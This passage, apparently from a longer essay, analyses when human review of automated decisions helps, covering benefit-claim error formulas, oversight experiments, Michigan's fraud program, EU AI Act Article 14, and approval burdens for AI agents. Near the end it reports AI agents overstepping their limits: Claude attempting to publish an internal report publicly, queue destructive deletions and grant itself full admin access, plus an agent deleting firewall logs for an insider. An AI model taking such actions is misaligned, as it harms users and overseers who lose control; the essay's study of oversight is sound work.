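Both failures affect whether review makes decisions more accurate. Let *e* be the share of cases that the software gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Review removes *e* × *d* of the errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it helps only if

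*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Human reviewers can catch many of a system's errors and still increase the total. Suppose the disability benefit software makes errors on 8,000 of 400,000 applications, or 2%. Officers catch half of these errors, which leaves 4,000. If they also wrongly override 3% of the 392,000 correct results, they add 11,760 new errors. The total rises to 15,760, or about 3.9% of applications.

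### Why a better system is harder to review

The officers in this example would have improved a worse system. The table keeps *d* at 50% and changes only the software's error rate.

| Software's error rate | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which review still helps | Error rate after review if officers wrongly override 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
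| 2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.2% |

As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct results to override by mistake. An officer who catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct results introduces more errors than they correct once the software's error rate falls below about 5.7%.

Her catch rate will probably fall as well. If she reads 7,500 files a year, she has about three errors a week to find at a 2% error rate and fewer than one at 0.5%. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when a system rarely fails in an obvious way. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes. If an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, she argued,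 then asking the operator to check that it is doing the job well is "an impossible task".

The formula gives every error the same weight, but some errors are worse than others. Suppose officers review only the 120,000 recommended refusals, and 2% of those are wrong. At the same rates as before, they approve payment for 1,200 people who qualify and 3,528 who don't. Accuracy falls, but a department that considers a wrong refusal more than about three times as bad as a wrong payment should still keep the review. It would have to state that preference openly, because it could no longer justify the review on grounds of accuracy.

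### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as the benefits officer does.

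On average, the combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). But they did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. The earlier example of 1,000 old benefit applications had the same pattern. A department that compares its officers' results only before and after they get the software will probably see an improvement, and may credit the officers for it.

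The averages combine two kinds of task with very different results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample found both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%.

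The software made errors at the same rate in both tasks, so the difference came from the reviewers. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If that's right, reviewers help most with tasks people already do well, which a department has the least reason to automate.

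These results warrant some caution because they varied greatly between experiments, and the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. The method also left out work that needs both a person and an AI, because it required tasks that each could do alone.

The experiments are also getting old, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, such as fake or genuine. An officer who checks a language model's summary of a 60-page medical file has a different job, because she must notice what the summary left out. Tasks that involved creating open-ended content showed a small average gain that wasn't statistically significant. But newer models outperform people at more tasks than 2023 models did. If the old pattern still holds, more reviewers now work in the conditions where adding a person made the results worse.

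### Overseers who followed good and bad advice alike

Catching discrimination is one of the main things lawmakers expect from human oversight. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight does this.

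In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train "fair" models, which ignored gender and nationality, and "generic" models, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

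That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and the rest had advice from a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how their chosen applicants had performed. They also told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

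The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which discriminated. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. The fair model did not remove their nationality bias.

The professionals ignored much of the advice, so this wasn't automation bias in the usual sense. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by simply following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. But the discriminatory advice still influenced the professionals as a group. A manager who saw how often they disagreed with the software might have wrongly concluded that they were filtering out its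 discriminatory advice.

The accuracy condition explains why frequent disagreement offers so little protection. If a reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, *d* equals *f*, and her review helps only if the software is wrong in more than half of cases. Few departments would launch software that inaccurate.

The experiment was somewhat artificial, because it is easier to be careless when choosing between two strangers for a few euros than when refusing a real mortgage. The generic models also scored higher for accuracy than the fair ones in the researchers' validation, so a professional who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow them. Real employers can create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness.

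People may also accept advice more readily when it matches what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that frontline public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. They also cite two experiments from the same year in which participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants did not trust an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

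Human reviewers may miss errors that match their own biases, which is a serious problem for a benefits department whose model learned from its officers' past decisions. If those officers were too suspicious of applicants with mental illness, the model will repeat their suspicion. Today's officers may share it and approve the model's mistaken recommendations, even though they would catch less familiar errors.

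### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can correct the software only if she could do the work without it. Doctors have tested whether this ability fades, using software that points out growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

The first direct evidence came from a Polish study that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025 (UCSF CODEX, *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

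The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, carried out before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

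| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For example, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The two studies also measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Yuichi Mori worked on both, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the difference.

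The evidence on loss of skill is mixed, and none of it concerns benefits officers. The possibility that officers lose skill still matters to the woman with the misread payslip, because her appeal depends on an officer who can assess a file without relying on the score. The department could have each officer decide one file in twenty without the software, which would keep officers in practice and let the department check whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

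### Michigan's fraud findings

Researchers can measure errors in experiments because they know the right answers. Government departments seldom know them, but Michigan's unemployment agency came close when it re-examined tens of thousands of its own decisions.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to set their penalties. The program decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results of its review of fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

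| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

*Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reported an earlier figure of 93%, based on the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed. The final figure of 85% is better to use.

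The findings that involved an investigator held up much better, and this is probably the best field evidence in favour of human involvement. It isn't a controlled comparison, because the cases the program referred may have been different from the start. The agency's figures also include only people who received a fraud penalty. To work out how many errors the investigators caught, one would also need to know how many people they cleared.

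According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. That helps explain why the program did so badly, because wage records can show that someone was overpaid but not whether she lied or misunderstood a form.

However, 44% is a very high reversal rate for cases that staff had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave reasons in an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had re-examined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income. Someone who earned all their wages in January therefore appeared to have worked while claiming benefits in February and March.

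Investigators who accepted the averaging method would have confirmed these findings however carefully they checked the sums. They caught almost none of these errors in the cases that ended in a penalty. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the method, the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few of the reversals may have involved real fraud that nobody could prove any longer.

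Another 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 5%, or about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment. A fraud finding requires an overpayment, so someone who read those files with that rule in mind should have noticed the error.

Michigan stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. This was sensible, since 85% of the fraud findings the program made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those with some human involvement.

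### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the most familiar explanation for why reviewers miss errors. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, which the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, so hiring more experienced reviewers would not fully solve the problem.

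Time pressure can look like automation bias, because an officer with forty seconds to review a case also accepts nearly everything, and it can make the bias worse. The EDPS cites a 2017 aviation study in which Mary Cummings describes how people stop looking for contradictory information once a computer offers a solution, especially when time is short. But an officer who would have caught the error given twelve minutes needs a smaller caseload, and a course on automation bias would do little to help her.

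Reviewers can't detect some errors from the file alone. If the records contained only quarterly totals, a Michigan investigator couldn't work out which weeks a man had worked, however carefully they read the file. The investigator had to telephone the man or his employer. A reviewer who is allowed to see only the data the software used will tend to miss the same errors.

Other reviewers lack the authority to act. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

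An officer may also have the authority to override a recommendation but be afraid to use it. If she overrides a correct recommendation, she alone has made the mistake, whereas if she confirms a wrong one, she can point out that the software made the same mistake. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

A department could find out which of these causes matters by changing one condition at a time in a test. If officers catch 30% of planted errors in four minutes and 60% in twelve, they need more time. If extra time doesn't help but seeing the original medical reports does, they were missing information. If they report errors in a confidential test but not similar ones in live files, the department should look at how managers treat officers who disagree.

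### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct remedy for automation bias is probably to ask the officer to record her own judgment before she sees the recommendation. The EDPS says that delaying the software's answer can reduce the bias, and that some radiology departments already encourage doctors to read the image first. But the officer then has to work through every file properly, which takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

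It could also increase wrong overrides. An officer who has written "approve" may defend her answer when the software correctly recommends refusal. The department should therefore measure both rates before and after the change. It should also ask officers for a judgment on each case, since general commitments may not be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated their criteria in advance, saw them set out in a table, and still followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

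The department can measure an officer's catch rate by planting test files that contain known errors, as airports do with fictional threats in X-ray images. An officer who sees 100 planted errors among her 7,500 files a year and catches 50 probably has a true catch rate between about 40% and 60%. To measure wrong overrides, the department must also include files in which it knows the software is right. Otherwise, an officer who catches every planted error would look excellent even if she also overturned a tenth of the correct results.

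Training can use errors in a similar way. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training later showed less automation bias. This seems more promising than telling officers that software can be wrong, which most of them presumably know.

The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker than its popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average. Explanations can even do harm. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose the right treatment less often when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. However, 2023 research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance. People valued explanations most when the task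 was hard, the explanation was simple and money was at stake.

These results may be compatible. An explanation helps if checking it is easier than doing the task again. If the explanation is "Refused because she last worked on March 3, see page 12", the officer can open page 12 and find that the payslip covered unused holiday. "Refused because of work history and medical factors" sounds reasonable but gives the officer nothing to check. Confidence scores also have another problem, which is that software can give a wrong answer a high score, as it did with the payslip.

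Tracking override rates takes little effort, but the rates are easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have relied on it too much, or it may usually have been right. Suppose three benefits officers each handle 7,500 files, of which the software gets 150 wrong.

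| Officer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only when the software is wrong | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Overrides 2% of files at random | 150 | 3 | 147 |
| Catches half the errors, wrongly overrides 3% | 296 | 75 | 221 |

The first two officers have identical override rates, although one is perfect and the other does no better than chance. The third overrides most often and makes the results worse. An override rate near zero is a good reason to investigate, but the department then has to find out whether the overrides were right, for instance by having a second officer decide a sample of the same files without seeing the machine's answer or the first officer's.

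Officers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been good, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

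A more ambitious remedy is to divide each case between the officer and the software. The software might calculate the applicant's income while the officer judges whether her illness prevents her from working. Vaccaro and colleagues think this could produce better results, but only three of their 106 experiments had tried it, and those showed a small average gain that could easily have been chance. Testing it further would be a good use of research money, since most departments ask officers to repeat work that the software may do better.

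### How Europe has tried to write the conditions into rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to turn some of these conditions into law. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that it applies to high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

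The article lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares this list with the causes of failure above.

| Why reviewers fail | What Article 14 requires the system to make possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Whether awareness changes what the overseer does |
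| Time pressure | Nothing specific | How long a review should take |
| Missing information | Understanding the system's abilities and limits, spotting anomalies, interpreting the output correctly | Whether she sees evidence that the system didn't use |
| Lack of authority | Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output, and stopping the system | Whether her managers let her do so |
| Penalties for disagreeing | Nothing specific | How her employer treats overrides |

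Some of the gaps are understandable, because Article 14 mainly regulates the product, and a company that builds recruitment software can't control how an employer treats its staff. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer with forty seconds per file could argue that she lacks support, but neither article sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

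The rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the rule where people need it most.

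An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Regulators therefore have no record yet of how Article 14 works in practice.

The EDPS's September 2025 guidance doesn't interpret the law or bind anyone, but it covers the gaps in Article 14 more fully. Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, it sets four conditions for effective oversight. The operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An officer who has the first three but cares mainly about hitting a target doesn't meet the last condition. The EDPS also asks organisations to give operators enough time for review and to protect them from consequences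 when they disagree.

In doubtful cases where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS usefully suggests that the organisation presume the decision is automated and apply effective oversight. Under that presumption, a Quebec insurer whose officers confirm every refusal could no longer cite their clicks as evidence of human judgment. However, the EDPS offers this as good practice and sets no percentage above which reliance counts as heavy.

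The EDPS also sets a more demanding standard for success than the AI Act's list of abilities. It considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and it wants regular external audits and standard measures of how well overseers perform. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of testing their human oversight. A standard measure would have to count wrong overrides as well as caught errors, because otherwise an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

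## The argument from security, and systems that act faster than people can check

Human reviewers may also have to catch attacks designed to get past them. The security argument for having a human at every stage is that a person can stop harmful output before it takes effect. An error, a manipulated input or a hijacked system does no harm until then, so each required approval adds a chance to stop it, and more approvals should make the system more secure.

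Adding people to a system can make it more or less secure, depending on how their approvals are combined. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling any one employee of the benefits department. If two employees must both approve a payment, and fooling one doesn't make it easier to fool the other, the attacker succeeds 0.25% of the time. But if any one of ten managers can release an urgent payment alone, an attacker who tries all ten succeeds about 40% of the time.

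### Attackers, faults and insiders

An approval protects against an outside attacker only if the approver can check something that the attacker doesn't control. Suppose someone poses as a supplier and asks the department to change the bank details on file. Software updates the record and prepares a payment of $2 million. The payment will match the record, so comparing the two won't expose the fraud, but the approver will discover it by telephoning the supplier at the number in the original contract.

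Attackers can also target the approver, which makes the person in the loop the weak point. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* describes a fraud against a British engineering firm in early 2024. The attacker used a deepfake to impersonate the firm's chief financial officer on a video call, and an employee in Hong Kong transferred millions to fake accounts. The centre recommends confirming sensitive requests through a second channel.

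Faulty software is in one respect easier to guard against, because nobody is trying to hide the fault. If the software reads an invoice for $40,000.00 as $4,000,000, an approver with the invoice in front of her will probably notice. She is less likely to notice a plausible error, such as the misread payslip, especially if automation bias makes her trust the software.

A rule that merely requires approval by "a human" does not stop an insider who can give that approval. A clerk who invents a supplier, for example, can approve the payment herself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Canada's cyber centre co-authored, describes an AI agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends holding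 any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. For this to work against insiders, the approver has to be someone other than the employee who made the request.

### A payment that can wait and an intrusion that cannot

Suppose the department makes 500 payments a year of $2 million each, one of them fraudulent, and can't recover the money once it is sent. A second approver who catches 60% of frauds saves an average of $1.2 million a year. If she spends half an hour on each payment, her time costs about $25,000 at $100 an hour. If the check also delays each payment by a day, the suppliers lose about $110,000 in interest at 4%. The check is worthwhile, and would be even if she caught only one fraud in ten.

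Now suppose that at 2 a.m. the department's security software detects an intruder copying files from an employee's laptop. The software could disconnect the laptop within seconds. If it needs approval first, the analyst on call will take 20 minutes to wake up, log in and read the alert. An intruder who reaches three more computers a minute will have reached 60 more by then, so the delay causes the harm that the approval was supposed to prevent.

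In a June 24 statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses much more quickly, in some cases cutting the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. If defenders have to wait until the office opens to get a response approved, the wait could use up all of that time.

The two examples differ in how much harm people can undo afterwards and how much it costs to wait. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that the approver catches it if it is, and *L* the loss that nobody could reverse later. Let *w* be the expected cost of waiting and *c* the cost of the approver's time. Approval in advance is worthwhile if

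*p* × *d* × *L* > *w* + *c*

For the payment, the left side is 1/500 × 0.6 × $2 million, or $2,400, and the right side is about $270. For the laptop, the possible mistake is disconnecting an innocent employee. Suppose 95% of alarms are false, the analyst recognizes 90% of those, and each wrongly disconnected employee loses $200 worth of work. Requiring the analyst's approval then saves about $170 per alarm. But if cleaning each additional infected computer costs $1,000, waiting for approval costs an average of $3,000 per alarm, even though only 5% of alarms are real. The department should therefore let the software disconnect the laptop and have a person review the decision afterwards.

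The formula leaves out correct actions that an approver wrongly stops. Including them would further weaken the case for approval. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss, and a department might reasonably give more weight to a disabled applicant's missed payment than to an equal loss of its own.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Cost of waiting an hour | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
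| Pay a supplier $2 million | Rarely | Small | Two people approve it first |
| Permanently delete old case files | No | Almost none | A person approves it first |
| Disconnect one laptop | Yes, within minutes | Possibly severe | Software acts and a person reviews it afterwards |
| Shut down a pump at a water plant during a suspected attack | The shutdown, but perhaps not its effects | Possibly severe | Engineers set limits in advance, and an operator on duty can intervene |

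The pump is the hardest of these cases, because acting wrongly and waiting too long can both do lasting damage. An operator who has thirty seconds to decide can't investigate much, so the useful human judgment comes earlier, when engineers decide under what conditions the software may stop the pump and what should take over when it does.

### What it would take to approve everything an agent does

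AI agents make the problem of speed much worse because they carry out long series of actions with software tools. Suppose the benefits department uses an agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour to update case records. If a person needs 20 seconds to approve each action, approving an hour of the agent's work takes 40,000 seconds, so the department would need about 11 people working without a pause to keep up with one agent.

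If the agent ran day and night, the department would need about 65 full-time employees, each working 1,500 hours a year, to check its work. That is more than the 53 reviewers it would need to spend 12 minutes on every benefit application. Ten agents would require about 650 employees. The department would be better off having the employees update the records themselves.

Twenty seconds is also too short to check many of the actions. Whether an agent should change a date in a file may depend on what it read forty actions earlier, so an approver who sees only the proposed change can't tell whether it makes sense. If she reads the earlier steps, the agent has to wait, and the department loses the speed it bought the agent for.

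### How people respond to approval requests

Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

But many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and about 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command-line action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

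According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. In effect, they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, which may be a better use of their attention if they keep monitoring the system.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour would make 50 requests in 90 seconds if every action needed permission.

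An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The results can also be used to test the claim that more checks mean more security. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the automatic check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding human approval would have improved the result by about half a percentage point. If the two had worked independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

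These figures should be read with some caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if something went wrong. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automatic check blocks safe ones.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Some of them may prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A department that wants real human judgment would probably get more of it by asking people to approve one plan than by asking them to approve 200 separate steps.

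### Controls that don't require constant approval

The most reliable alternative is to limit what an agent can access. If the benefits agent has no access to the payment system, it can't send a payment, even if it malfunctions or someone manipulates it. Unlike an approver, this limit works as well on the thousandth action as on the first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents only the access their task requires and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

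A department can choose narrow limits even for a very capable agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing capability. These limits are hard to keep in practice because wider access makes an agent more useful. When an agent can't finish a task, someone will be tempted to extend its permissions and may then forget to withdraw them.

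People can then focus their approvals on irreversible actions. If 1% of the agent's 2,000 actions an hour need approval, one person has three minutes for each of the 20 requests. The May 2026 guidance recommends requiring approval where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also says that the designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* similarly lets agencies keep people either in or on the loop, while providing for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

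Departments can also shorten the list of actions that need approval by making more actions reversible. The software could keep deleted files for 30 days, or hold new payments until the next morning. An employee can then correct a mistake that nobody caught in advance, and the approver is less likely to tire because she has fewer requests to review.

Other safeguards, such as a limit on an agent's speed, protect a department only if someone is monitoring the agent and has the power to stop it. Suppose an agent may send up to 100 payments an hour of up to $500 each. If the monitoring team notices a fault and stops the agent within two hours, the department can lose at most $100,000. If the fault starts on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, it can lose $3 million. Managers can use the speed limit to work out how quickly the team has to respond.

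Agents can work faster than people can follow and produce very long logs, so monitoring them requires software that picks out unusual actions. The logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them. Whoever watches the agent must be able to switch it off without first going to a director, and needs a way to restore records the agent has only partly updated. According to TECHNATION's *Cyber Intelligence Quarterly Briefing* (2026), members of the Canadian industry group kept asking who owned an agent, what it could reach and who could switch it off. A department that can't answer those questions shouldn't rely much on an approval button.

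### Incidents with the laboratories' own agents in 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. If California wins, a company could be held responsible for its agents' actions even if no employee approved them.

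It is hardly practical for people to read every message when many agents work together. If a group of agents exchanged 70,000 messages during a test, one person reading each for 20 seconds would need about 389 hours, or about ten working weeks. People would have a better chance of stopping an attack if software halted the test as soon as an agent tried to reach a system outside the test.

Anthropic describes three cases among its own staff in which an automatic check blocked an action by Claude before it took effect, so people still had a choice. In one, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In another, it tried to shut down processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, it tried to assign full administrative control when the task called only for read access to billing. After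 each block, Claude found a safer way or asked the user. These cases show the advantage of an automatic stop before a human decision, which is that the person can take an hour to think without anything happening in the meantime. They don't show how often the check fails, since they are three successes that the company chose to publish.

In August, after another report of an agent behaving in unintended ways, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to keep a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents' actions. It also advised them to use agents only for low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access. The advice about access is probably more valuable, since it protects a user who has stopped reading approval requests.

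### Canada's position on cyber security and lethal force

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the federal signals intelligence agency, recommends roughly this combination of controls. In its list of ten actions, the Centre tells organisations to put human checkpoints into automated workflows, keep records that auditors can follow, and add rate limits and emergency shutdown procedures for high-impact actions. In the same document, it encourages organisations to consider using AI in their defences, because AI can shorten the time between an attack and its containment, but it wants people to stay involved in high-impact decisions.

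These two pieces of advice conflict when a high-impact decision is also urgent. It is easy to let software disconnect one laptop, but disconnecting a hospital's whole network could stop an attack or interrupt patients' care. The centre's list doesn't cover who should decide when only minutes are left. A hospital would have to settle this in advance, for instance by letting software isolate office computers at once while a manager on duty decides about clinical systems.

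The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* confirms that the centre joined agencies from Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in the May 2026 guidance on agents. The centre has also joined guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. That guidance, CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, warns that AI models of industrial processes can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. A summary by Cyber Compliance Watch lists human oversight and the inclusion of AI in incident response plans among the guidance's safety practices.

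None of this guidance binds private companies. The federal directive binds departments, but it concerns decisions about people and exempts national security systems. An agent that maintains a department's servers would usually fall outside it, although its mistake could stop thousands of benefit payments. The federal consultation on agents, which closed on September 23, also covered the reporting of serious incidents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026).

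National Defence's 2017 policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, separately commits the Canadian Armed Forces to maintaining appropriate human involvement in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force. Death is irreversible, so the case for requiring a person's approval is strongest when an officer has time to verify a target. It is much weaker for a ship's defences against an incoming missile, when waiting could kill the crew. A commander who decides beforehand when those defences may fire is also involved, but she can't see what they will be firing at. The word "appropriate" allows both arrangements, so the commitment alone doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each use of force.
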